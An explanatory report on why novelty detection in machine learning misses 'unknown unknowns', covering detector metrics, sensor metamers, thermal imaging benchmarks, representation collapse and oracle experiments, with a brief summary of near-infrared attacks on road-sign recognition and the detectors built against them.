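# Unknown unknowns in machine learning: why novelty detection is incomplete and how safety engineering responds

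## What unknown unknowns are, and the terms needed to discuss them

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is a condition that matters to a system's safety and that neither its designers nor its trained model has represented. Suppose engineers train the vision system of an automated car on street images full of cars, lorries, bicycles and pedestrians. After the car goes into service, a person rides past on a one-wheeled electric board, a product that was not yet on sale when the engineers collected their images. The camera records the rider well enough, but the system has no category for the board and is likely to label the rider a pedestrian, since most of the picture is an upright person. The planning software may then predict that the rider will move at walking pace, although the board travels about as fast as a bicycle.

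The example of the board comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) lists the Onewheel, a commercial product of this kind, among the novelties that an automated car can meet. The board is a novel input, meaning an input of a kind absent from the training data. Researchers also call such inputs out-of-distribution, open-set or anomalous. The car is still inside its operational domain, the conditions for which its designers built it, such as city streets by day in dry weather. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses "open world" for surroundings in which a system will meet new objects, vehicles or diseases even while it stays within that domain.

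*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) gives two reasons not to build a complete model of the street. First, nobody can list every precondition of an action. For example, a car engine needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also won't start if there is a potato in the tail pipe. Second, even if someone could write down a complete model, it would need an enormous training set, because error grows roughly with the complexity of a model divided by the amount of training data. The second argument has lost some force since 2017, as training sets have grown to the size of the internet, but the first is as strong as it was then.

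### Two meanings of one phrase

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002, and machine learning researchers have since used it to mean two things.

Dietterich defines known unknowns as the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as the aspects that the system's models do not capture. This definition concerns the fit between a model and the world, so a system can have unknown unknowns before anything has gone wrong. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) use the phrase in much the same way in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They connect it to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which can be assigned a probability, from uncertainty, which cannot.

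Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. He thought that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. But this leaves out events that nobody has conceived of. Lehman and colleagues cite the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who replied that nobody could have stated the probability of the wheel's invention before it existed, because stating it would have required inventing the wheel. The car's engineers have a similar problem. They can set aside some probability for "anything we have not thought of", and past surprises may be a rough guide to its size, but they cannot work out from it what the thing will look like or how fast it will move.

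In its other meaning, an unknown unknown is an error that a model makes with high confidence. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a firm that uses a model to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If the model passes a hateful page with low confidence, the page is a known unknown, since the firm at least has a warning. If the model passes it with high confidence, the page is an unknown unknown. The firm will usually never hear about the mistake, so Attenberg and colleagues paid people to hunt for such pages. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) adopted this definition and illustrated it with a model trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the model may learn to rely on it and label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Google Research's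 *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* uses the term in the same way.

From here on, this report uses "unknown unknown" in Dietterich's sense, but only for conditions that affect safety and that neither the designers nor the model account for. A "confident error" is a wrong output given with high confidence.

The two overlap, but a case can fit one without the other. The mislabelled white dog is a confident error caused by a gap in the data, but everybody who builds a pet classifier knows that white dogs exist. The one-wheeled board, which nobody foresaw, might get 40% for pedestrian and 35% for cyclist. Because confidence is low, a cautious car would slow down, and no confident error occurs. Novelty does not always lower confidence, however. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) states that "uncertain is not unknown" and adds that unknown inputs need not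 look uncertain to a learning system.

### Four nested spaces

Dietterich draws four nested regions. The innermost is the task, which covers the distinctions the system must make to do its job, such as telling a lorry from a bicycle. The next is the modelled space, which covers everything the system's features can express. The third is the known space, which covers what the designers know about. The outermost is the possible, which has no evident boundary.

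Known unknowns lie inside the modelled space. Whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out is one example, because the software has a variable for the pedestrian's path and can assign probabilities to several outcomes. Unknown unknowns, in the narrow sense used here, lie outside the known space altogether. A third category covers things the team knows about but did not model. Horses could be an example, if the team knows that people ride them on roads but never collected pictures of any. Dietterich's 2017 wording would count the horses as unknown unknowns too, since the model does not capture them. The two categories are worth separating because the team can list horses as a known gap but cannot list something nobody has thought of.

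Things also move between the regions. A one-wheeled board is merely possible while nobody on the team has heard of it. It becomes known when an engineer sees one, and modelled once the team has collected images and retrained the network.

Dietterich argues that the modelled space of a narrow system is no larger than its task, because training produces only the features needed to separate the known classes. Foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and reused for many tasks, expand the modelled space until it nearly fills the known space, though what they have learned may be unreliable. A Onewheel would still be novel to such a model, but the model should have features that distinguish it from familiar objects. The modelled space probably even extends slightly beyond the known space, as a network trained on billions of web images may well have features for objects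 that no one on the car's design team could name.

### From image to answer

A neural network classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. To train one, engineers collect images and people label each one with a class, such as "pedestrian" or "lorry". The network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training algorithm runs images through the network, compares the outputs with the labels and computes a loss, a single number that grows with the errors. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many times. The loss rarely reaches zero, and the National Academies committee points out that even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee zero loss on new ones.

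Inside the trained network, the image turns step by step into a list of numbers called features. The list that reaches the last layer is the representation, and everything the classifier does afterwards depends on it alone. In Dietterich's example it has 1,024 entries, $z_1$ to $z_{1024}$. For each class $k$ the last layer multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $\ell_k = \sum_j w_{jk} z_j$. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities:

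$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\ell_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\ell_{k'})}$$

Suppose a toy classifier with three classes gives the rider on the board scores of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car. The formula turns these into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The percentages always add up to 100%, so nothing remains for "none of the above". The 93.6% compares the pedestrian label only with the other two. It doesn't measure how closely the rider resembles the pedestrians in the training data, although it is easy to read it that way.

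### Novelty detectors and how to read their results

A novelty detector is the usual way to add the missing answer. It compares a new input with the network's training data, in most designs using the input's representation, and computes a novelty score $A(x)$. If the score is above a threshold that engineers have set, the detector raises an alarm and the system discards the classifier's answer; otherwise the system uses the answer. In a car, the alarm might make the planner slow down and leave a wide gap. The National Academies committee wants every learned component to have its own detector.

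A direction of variation is any way in which inputs can differ, such as size, colour or speed. A detector that works on the representation can respond only to differences that the representation preserves, and training tends to discard differences that are not needed for the task.

Setting the threshold to miss fewer novel inputs causes more false alarms. Dietterich's group trained a detector on images of the letters A and B and tested it with C to Z as the novel inputs. To miss fewer than 5% of the novel letters, they had to accept false alarms on half of the As and Bs.

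Researchers mostly summarise this trade with two numbers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages over all thresholds, which makes it handy for comparing methods and rather less handy for someone who has to install one of them at a single setting. The miss rate at 95% acceptance starts from a setting. One places the threshold where 95% of normal inputs pass, then counts the share of novel inputs that pass with them. Papers call this FPR@95 or FPR95, because they treat "normal" as the positive class and a novel input that slips through as a false positive. (Some compute the mirror image, the share of normal inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of novel ones, so it pays to check.)

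If a car passes 1,000 ordinary road users in an hour, a detector that accepts 95% of them as familiar will still raise 50 false alarms. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said in a webinar that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, while safety engineers would like about one error in a billion (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

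### The stream insects

An older case shows how a classifier that works well on its own test set can fail when it meets something new. Biologists judge the health of a stream by the insects living in it, and the mix of species helps them tell which pollutants have been in the water. For a yearly survey run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, people net stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, and experts identify each specimen in a laboratory, at least to the genus. This work is slow and tedious, so Dietterich's group at Oregon State University trained a vision system on 54 taxa (species or groups of species) that cover most of these insects in the Pacific Northwest. Dietterich later reported that it was right about 90% of the time.

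The group then considered using the classifier on real samples. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net also brings up leaves, twigs, worms and rubbish. The classifier divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so it would label every twig as an insect. The researchers hoped it would at least give such objects low confidence, so they tried rejecting low-confidence images. In 2011 the equal error rate of this method was about 20%. This means that, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it rejected about one in five images of the trained taxa as novel and accepted about one in five novel objects as known insects.

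Suppose a tray holds 1,000 objects, 700 of them from the 54 taxa. The rule rejects 140 of those 700 and keeps 560, of which about 56 get the wrong name if accuracy stays at 90%. It also accepts 60 of the 300 foreign objects. The final count then has 620 entries. Nearly one in five is wrong, and slightly more than half of the errors are foreign objects. Dietterich judged the system unusable until someone dealt with the novel classes.

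The tools have improved a great deal in the fifteen years since. Tests now include novel classes from the start. *AquaMonitor* (2025), a collection of about 2.7 million images of aquatic invertebrates, sets aside classes for testing novelty detection, though these contain only 72 individual animals. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 95% accuracy on known insect species from Central America. Its detector reaches an AUROC of 0.961 and an FPR95 of 16.1% on novel species from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Under the usual definition of FPR95, this means that about one in six novel insects still passes as a known species.

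Their comparisons also show why one number is not enough to judge a detector. Of two earlier methods, CADRef has a better AUROC than Mahalanobis++ (0.931 against 0.909) but a worse FPR95 (25.1% against 22.0%). The kind of novelty matters at least as much as the method. NECO, a detector from 2024, scores 0.955 when the novel insects are not moths, but only 0.795 when they are unfamiliar species from the same region as the known ones. These unfamiliar species can share wing shape, texture and colour with a species in the training set. Tan and colleagues observe that their representations may then lie so close to that species that the model makes a confident error.

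## What the sensor does not record

In the one-wheeled board example, the camera recorded the board well enough, and the problem arose inside the network. Some differences never reach the network, because the sensor gives the same reading for two physically different things. Dietterich's *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) lists insufficient sensors as a separate kind of perception failure, alongside novel objects and novel imaging conditions.

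### Three numbers for a whole spectrum

The light that reaches a camera is a mixture of wavelengths, and its spectrum is the amount of light at each of them. An ordinary colour camera reduces this spectrum to three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each of these channels responds more strongly to some wavelengths than to others. Its reading is the sum, over all wavelengths, of the incoming light times the channel's sensitivity:

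$$c_k = \sum_{\lambda} s_k(\lambda)\, r(\lambda)$$

Here $r(\lambda)$ is the light arriving at wavelength $\lambda$, $s_k(\lambda)$ is the sensitivity of channel $k$ at that wavelength, and $c_k$ is the channel's reading. The relation is accurate enough that researchers use it to simulate colour images from measured spectra, as in *Physically Plausible Spectral Reconstruction from RGB Images* (2020).

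To keep the sums small, suppose that light comes in only five bands, and that two patches of paint send the camera these amounts:

| Band | Paint 1 | Paint 2 | Red sensitivity | Green sensitivity | Blue sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 nm | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 nm | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 550 nm | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 nm | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 650 nm | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

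The red reading for paint 1 is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 5, and for paint 2 it is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 5. Both paints also give a green reading of 8 and a blue reading of 5. The paints differ in every band, yet the camera outputs (5, 8, 5) for both. Colour scientists call such spectra metamers.

The difference between the two paints, (−1, 2, −2, 2, −1), adds up to zero in all three channels. Adding any multiple of it to either spectrum therefore leaves the readings unchanged, as long as no band drops below zero. With five bands and three channels, there are two independent directions like this one. Real spectra have many more. *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (Fu, Souza and colleagues, 2024) uses spectra of 31 bands between 400 and 700 nanometres, so a three-channel camera cannot detect variation in at least 28 independent directions.

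Suppose engineers train a novelty detector on walls in paint 1, and somebody repaints a wall in paint 2. Let $x_1$ be a wall in paint 1, $x_2$ the repainted wall, $S$ the sensor and $A$ the novelty score. If $S(x_1) = S(x_2)$, then $A(S(x_1)) = A(S(x_2))$ for any $A$. A larger network, a better scoring function or a longer training run makes no difference, because the score is still computed from the same readings.

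Real cameras depart from the equation in two ways. A lens blurs each wavelength slightly differently, so two metamers that match in the middle of a surface may differ a little near its edges. Fu and colleagues found that this blur can sometimes help software tell them apart. Noise has the opposite effect, because it hides small differences in the recorded values. In one photograph of real and imitation food that Fu and colleagues discuss, a point on a real red pepper and a point on a fake one have the readings (86, 21, 10) and (86, 21, 8). These differ by only two units of blue, although the measured spectra differ substantially in the red part.

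### Guessing the missing part

A network processes a whole picture rather than a single pixel, so perhaps it could infer the missing spectrum from context. Something shaped like a leaf, for instance, usually has a leaf's spectrum. *Hyperspectral recovery from RGB images using Gaussian Processes* (2018) sets out two conditions under which this can work: the spectra reaching the camera must vary in only a few of the possible ways, and metamers must be rare among them. Everyday scenes often meet both conditions, and software that reconstructs spectra from colour images scores very well on standard tests.

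Fu and colleagues tested what happens when metamers are common. They altered each spectrum in the test images while barely changing the colour readings, then ran existing networks on the results. All the networks had very poor spectral accuracy because they gave nearly the same reconstruction for the original and altered scenes. MST++, a leading network, also predicted almost identical spectra for the two peppers, and neither was correct.

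When the researchers trained the same network on the collection that includes the peppers, its average relative error on that collection was 24%. When they trained it on a larger set of outdoor scenes instead, its error on the same collection was 163%. Differences between the recording devices cause part of that gap, so metamers don't explain all of it.

Guessing from context is of limited help in novelty detection, because it relies on new scenes resembling old ones, and a detector is needed when they don't. For example, a guess from context gives a plastic plant the spectrum of a leaf when the plants around it are real.

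### Ultraviolet, heat and the human eye

Outside a camera's range, all three sensitivities in the equation are zero, so light at those wavelengths can change by any amount without changing the readings. Suppose a road authority tries out a new surface coating that looks exactly like ordinary asphalt but reflects more ultraviolet light and is slippery when wet. If a car's camera doesn't respond to ultraviolet, its pictures of the two surfaces are identical, so a novelty detector that works on those pictures will pass the new coating as familiar, and the difference in grip may become apparent only when the car brakes.

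A colour camera also cannot record heat, because warm objects give off infrared light at wavelengths far beyond its range. By day, a parked car with a warm engine can look just like one that has stood there all night, although the warm one may be more likely to pull out.

People who label or review the images can't supply this missing information. Human eyes also reduce a spectrum to three signals, and they don't respond to ultraviolet or heat radiation. Reviewers at a screen see only what the camera recorded. Someone standing next to the two peppers might notice a difference that the photograph has lost, because the eye's sensitivities differ somewhat from a camera's. Labelers working from the photograph mark both as "pepper", and the network is trained to treat that label as correct.

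### Light that cameras record and people cannot see

Cameras also record light that people cannot see. According to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), typical camera sensors in automated vehicles respond to near-infrared light between 780 and 1,000 nanometres, while human sight ends at about 760. This light appears in the image as red, purple or magenta. A filter in front of the sensor would block it, but many car makers leave the filter out. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, attribute the omission to cost and to the filter's side effects, which include poorer vision in low light and trouble with lane markings.

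An attacker can use this to make a camera misread a road sign that looks normal to passers-by. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) tested the effect on four cameras and two kinds of sign-recognition software. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of attempts indoors with everything stationary, and in at least 80.5% outdoors from a moving vehicle. Zimmer and colleagues also reached success rates of up to 100%, including from a vehicle driving at up to 30 km/h. They could choose which wrong sign the software reported, which matters because a stop sign read as a speed limit is more dangerous than one the software fails to recognise.

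Both teams also built detectors. The one in *Invisible Reflections* caught 96% of the attacks. Zimmer and colleagues report an F1 score of up to 99% for theirs, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. These detectors work because the infrared light leaves a trace in the recording that software alone can find. The car needs another sensor to detect the ultraviolet coating, which leaves no trace in the recording.

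### How to tell that a measurement is missing

*Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) describes a community health centre that has no CT scanner and wants to train a diagnostic model on its patient records. When patients have a cough and shortness of breath, the staff record asthma or pneumonia. A few of these patients have lung cancer, which the staff can't diagnose without a scan, so their cases are in the training data labelled as asthma or pneumonia.

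Zhang and colleagues call such a hidden class an unknown unknown. Lung cancer isn't one in the narrower sense used here, because doctors already know of it. Their other example, an aircraft detector, fits better. Its signals are too poor to distinguish a new type of aircraft from an old one, so the new type goes into the records under the old name until someone asks why the detector performs so badly.

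When a model performs badly, people usually blame the algorithm or ask for more labelled examples, as Zhao, Zhang and Zhou (2021) point out in a later version of *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, helps to check whether too little data is the problem. The National Academies committee notes that if the curve is still rising, more data will improve the model. If it has levelled off at poor accuracy, the remaining errors may come from noisy measurements, labelling mistakes or aspects of the surroundings that nobody measured. The committee wants engineers to find out which, and to ask whether better sensors would help. Sometimes they won't, because no camera on the car can see round a corner.

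Engineers still can't tell from a flat curve whether there is a hidden class. Zhang and colleagues explain that low confidence can result from a hidden class, but also from two known classes that the existing measurements don't separate well. They address this by trying new measurements and examining the results.

Engineers first train a model that may decline to answer. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, a smaller amount $\theta$ (below 0.5) for a refusal, and 0 for a correct answer, so the model should refuse whenever its best guess has a probability below $1-\theta$. If it refuses too often, the engineers list candidate measurements and obtain each one for a few of the training examples. They then retrain the model with each candidate in turn and look for the one that gives the lowest average penalty.

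Measurements cost money, so the search drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. With eight candidates and a budget of 2,400 measurements, an even split gives each candidate 300. Three rounds of 800 instead give the eventual winner 100, 200 and then 400 measurements, or 700 in all. After the search, the original model still classifies the cases it was confident about, and the model with the extra measurement handles the rest. People then examine any cases that neither model can classify.

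One test used motion sensors that volunteers wore on nine parts of the body. The researchers kept the data from one sensor and randomly relabelled the jogging examples as walking or running. The method then chose which of the other eight sensors to add. For eight of the nine starting sensors, it chose one of the two most useful additions. For the ninth, its choice allowed 91.8% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the best option.

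In a second test, on handwritten digits, the benefit of the effort depended on how informative the starting description was. Accuracy rose from 57% to 87% at the largest budget in the results when the starting description was the least informative, but fell slightly, from 93.4% to 92.5%, when it was the most informative.

These tests hide a class by random relabelling, which gives similar joggers two different labels and so lowers the model's confidence. But if the staff of the health centre recorded every cancer case as asthma, the model could learn to predict asthma with high confidence, and nothing would look wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume that confident predictions are correct, and argue that without this assumption the problem is intractable unless someone can supply the true labels. This is reasonable, but it means the method finds hidden classes that cause confusion and can miss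 those that cause confident errors. It also chooses only from a list of candidates, so it can select the CT scanner only if someone has included it.

A simpler policy is to measure many variables from the start. A project description in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* recommends that AI systems consider as many variables as possible to detect anomalous data and unexpected side effects. In the five-band example, adding a fourth channel that responds only to the 550 nm band separates the two paints, because it reads 6 for paint 1 and 4 for paint 2. But a third paint with the spectrum (3, 4, 6, 0, 5) still matches paint 1 on all four channels.

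### A new sensor and an old model

Adding a sensor puts the missing difference into the data, but a model may still be unable to use it. Thermal cameras have become a popular way to test this. They record the infrared light that objects give off, and software usually turns the measurements into a picture with artificial colours. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have been trained on far more ordinary photographs than thermal images.

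*RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, 2025) tested 19 such models on more than 1,600 yes-or-no questions about pairs of visible and thermal images, and even the strongest struggled with the thermal images. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on about 55,000 questions. Most models could tell a thermal image from an ordinary photograph, but the open models mostly scored between 37% and 61% when asked which of two people had the warmer forehead, nose or chest. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% and people scored 84%. Two of the smaller models sometimes gave 37°C as the temperature of a body part, apparently because that is normal body temperature rather than because of anything in the image.

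The results improve from one generation to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57% on the comparison of two people, 17 points below its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for the temperature at a marked point, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average error of 3.26 degrees, compared with 1.86 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.73 for people. The models may have overtaken people on this task first because reading a temperature off a colour scale is more familiar than working out which person is warmer.

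Training on thermal images also helps. After Shrivastava and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen-VL 2.5, on them, its average error in counting people in street scenes fell from 3.55 to 1.85, close to the human figure of 1.73. Its accuracy on the comparison of two people rose from 44% to only 58%. The paper's abstract calls the gains marginal, which understates the improvement in counting.

*Thermo-VL* (2026) extends Molmo, an open model, to thermal images. On questions that pair a visible image with a thermal one, Molmo scores 75.8% and the extended model 89.0%. On questions with only a thermal image, the score rises just from 81.2% to 82.2%, so most of the benefit comes from learning to combine the two kinds of image. The score on visible images alone stays at 88.7%.

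A car maker that adds a thermal camera therefore also needs thermal images of ordinary traffic, so that the network can learn to use them and the novelty detector has a record of what is normal. Even then, if none of the labels depends on temperature, training may discard the temperature differences the camera was added to record.

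## What the learned representation discards

Even when the sensor records a difference, the network's representation may omit it. The National Academies committee calls deep networks "lazy", meaning that they learn only what the training task requires. A network trained on labelled images learns features that separate each class from the others. A network trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of images, learns features that capture how its training images vary. A new class may differ from the known ones along a direction that never varied in training. Neither training task requires the network to represent that difference, and if the network omits it, a detector that works on the representation will not find the class novel along that direction.

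The words "along that direction" matter because a new object usually differs in several ways at once. The one-wheeled board has an unusual outline and an unusual way of moving, and either could raise the novelty score. The committee's argument is most worrying when the network has no feature for the difference that matters for safety.

### Three measurements of a vehicle

Suppose an automated car measures each nearby vehicle's length $x_1$ and height $x_2$ in metres, and its sideways speed $x_3$ in metres per second, relative to the direction the vehicle faces. Engineers train a small network to tell cars from lorries. Ordinary vehicles move in the direction they face, so $x_3$ is 0 throughout the training data. A manufacturer then releases a car whose wheels turn 90 degrees, which lets it slide sideways into a parking space or the next lane.

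The trained network turns the three measurements into two features:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

An ordinary car 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres high has the measurements (4.5, 1.5, 0) and the representation (6, 3). The new car, sliding sideways at 2 metres per second, has the measurements (4.5, 1.5, 2) but the same representation. Any novelty score computed from the representation is therefore the same for both cars. If the score is the distance to the nearest training example, and the ordinary car is in the training data, the new car scores zero, the lowest possible novelty score.

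The zeros in the third column come from the training procedure. Training adjusts each of these weights in proportion to the input it multiplies, and $x_3$ is always 0, so fitting the labels never changes the weights in that column. Most procedures also shrink all weights slightly at every step to keep the network simple. A weight that starts at 0.3 and loses 0.1% per step is down to about 0.00001 after 10,000 steps. Without the shrinking it would stay at 0.3, and the new car's sideways speed would shift the feature by 0.6, but only because of the weight's starting value.

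Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, give a more general version of this example. Their network has an encoder $A$, which produces the representation, and a last layer with weights $w$. Training looks for the $A$ and $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-y\, w^{\top} A x}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lVert A \rVert^2\right)$$

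Here $y$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The first term is the average loss, and the second penalizes large weights, with a strength $\lambda$ that the engineers choose. Suppose the two classes differ along a single direction, and nothing else about the inputs is related to the class. Putting weight on any other direction raises the penalty without lowering the loss, so the best encoder puts none there.

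A network trained on labels may discard a direction even when the training data varies along it. Vehicle colour varies a great deal but doesn't help to tell cars from lorries, so the best encoder drops it, along with sideways speed.

Deep networks are not linear, but Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, had already proved a similar result without assuming linearity. Their result concerns features that are the same across the whole training set and independent of the features that determine the class, such as the general look of an X-ray in a set of only X-rays. If a representation holds only the minimum information needed to predict the labels, it holds none about such features. They add that real training may not reduce the representation to this minimum, and that their experiments don't directly measure how much information about these features remains.

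In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues measured how far the compression goes in practice. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 features, on eight narrow collections, including tissue slides, satellite images and photographs of food. In six of the eight, 64 directions accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the representation. The two exceptions were rocks and household waste, where images vary widely within each class. Even in the other six collections, novel images nearly always produced more activity outside the main directions than normal ones did, so the networks severely weaken the differences between novel and normal images but rarely erase them.

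### Where a detector can still help

A detector that reads the raw measurements could still catch the sideways car, because in this example the automated car measures sideways speed and the encoder discards it afterwards. If the automated car had no way of measuring sideways speed, its readings for the two vehicles would be identical and no software could tell them apart, just as no software can recover ultraviolet light that an ordinary camera did not record.

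The simplest such detector is a range check. Engineers record the smallest and largest value of each measurement in the training data, and the detector raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. With some measurement noise, the recorded range for sideways speed might be −0.1 to 0.1, so a value of 2 would raise the alarm. Range checks take almost no effort or computation, so it makes sense to add them for speeds, sizes, temperatures and other quantities that have a name and a unit.

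Range checks are of little use on images. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers between 0 and 255, and a photograph of a new kind of vehicle stays within that range. The novelty is in how the pixels combine, so a detector that works on raw images needs a model of how pixels combine in normal images.

Such models have had mixed results. One approach trains a network to compress and rebuild images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, got AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.98 with this method on handwritten digits, but at most 0.61 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. A diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, had a similar problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*,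 added noise to pictures of textures and used the model to remove it. The model often reconstructed the pictures accurately, although it had never trained on that collection. Its errors were therefore a very poor sign of novelty for the textures, though they worked reasonably well for photographs of plants and animals.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, instead measure how much of the input the network leaves unused. They choose a type of network whose calculation for any one input reduces to a single linear step, then compare the weights of that step with the input. The further apart the two are in direction, the less of the input affected the output, and the higher the novelty score. Adding this score to an ordinary distance score reduced the number of missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests. The average gain was smaller, with a mean AUROC of 0.946 across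 the eight datasets in their main comparison, against 0.939 for the best earlier method.

Sivaprasad and Fritz make the comparison on the image itself when looking for small defects, such as a scratch on a manufactured part. For unfamiliar kinds of object, they compare the features of a later layer, so a difference lost before that layer does not affect the score.

Finally, the encoder may keep the difference, and then detection depends on the score. Suppose the network had a third feature equal to $0.01\,x_3$. The sideways car would differ from an ordinary one by 0.02 in this feature. If ordinary cars differed from one another by 0.5 in the other features, a plain distance score would hardly change. A score that divides each feature by its usual spread would rise sharply, because the third feature is otherwise always close to zero.

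Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of directions matters in four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a standard score called the Mahalanobis distance. When they limited the score to the directions that best separated a particular novel collection from ImageNet, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one novel collection made detection worse on others, so engineers who don't know what novelty to expect can't choose the best directions in advance.

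### Measuring what is lost

When a detector misses a novel object, engineers want to know whether to improve the representation or the score. To find out, Garrepalli trains a classifier, called an oracle, on examples of both the known and the novel classes. A real detector has no examples of the novel classes, but the oracle's performance is an estimate of how well a detector could do with a given representation.

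Garrepalli trained networks on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a similar collection, and treated the remaining classes as novel. Garrepalli then trained the oracle to tell known from novel using only the networks' representations, and tested it on held-out images. For comparison, a second set of networks trained on all the classes. Some networks learned only to classify, while others also learned to reconstruct the image from the representation.

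| Known classes | Training task | Best novelty score | Oracle | Oracle, network trained on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of CIFAR-10 | Classify | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| 6 of CIFAR-10 | Classify and reconstruct | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| 80 of CIFAR-100 | Classify | 0.717 | 0.803 | 0.822 |
| 80 of CIFAR-100 | Classify and reconstruct | 0.724 | 0.828 | 0.857 |

The numbers are AUROCs, and each oracle figure is for the better of two types of oracle. In the first row, the best novelty score reaches 0.776 and the oracle reaches 0.905 on the same representation, because the representation contains information that the score does not use. The further rise to 0.987 roughly measures what the network discarded because it trained on only six classes.

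Learning to reconstruct the image nearly closes the second gap on CIFAR-10, as expected, since a network can't rebuild an image from features that leave most of it out. Yet the best novelty score improves by only 0.011. Garrepalli concludes that researchers should concentrate on better ways to score novelty, although the lower oracle results on CIFAR-100 suggest that representations also need to improve when there are many known classes. With 80 known classes, a novel object is more likely to share features with one of them. The networks also reached at most 58% classification accuracy on CIFAR-100, so their representations were probably poorer than a current system's.

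Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck by its fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have. However, the overlap appears in a plot of only two dimensions, and the AUROC comes from a single score. An oracle might still have found a difference between cats and dogs in the other dimensions.

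For larger networks they did train an oracle, to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from other classes. The largest model in their comparison was a version of DINOv2, a foundation model trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. Even with its features, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, so in more than one in twenty random pairs of a novel and a normal image, the oracle ranks the normal one as more novel.

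Li and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call this error irreducible and argue that no detector based on these features can remove it. Their oracle is a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary between the two groups, and a more flexible classifier might remove part of the error. The gap between the oracle and the best ordinary detector was also large, so even for DINOv2 much of the difficulty came from the score.

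### Different images with the same representation

Oracle experiments need novel images that somebody has already collected. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead built images that a network can hardly distinguish from a given photograph. They called these images model metamers, after colours that look the same despite having different spectra.

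To make one, they ran a photograph through the network and recorded the activity at a chosen layer. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image step by step until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. They accepted the result only if its activity matched the photograph's far more closely than two random images match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

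People then tried to sort the metamers into 16 categories. Those that Feather and colleagues had matched at an early layer still looked much like the original photographs. When they matched one of the last layers instead, many of the metamers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. This happened with all ten standard image networks in the main experiments, including five trained on larger image collections than the others. It also happened with networks trained without labels, and with two speech networks whose metamers people could no longer recognise as words.

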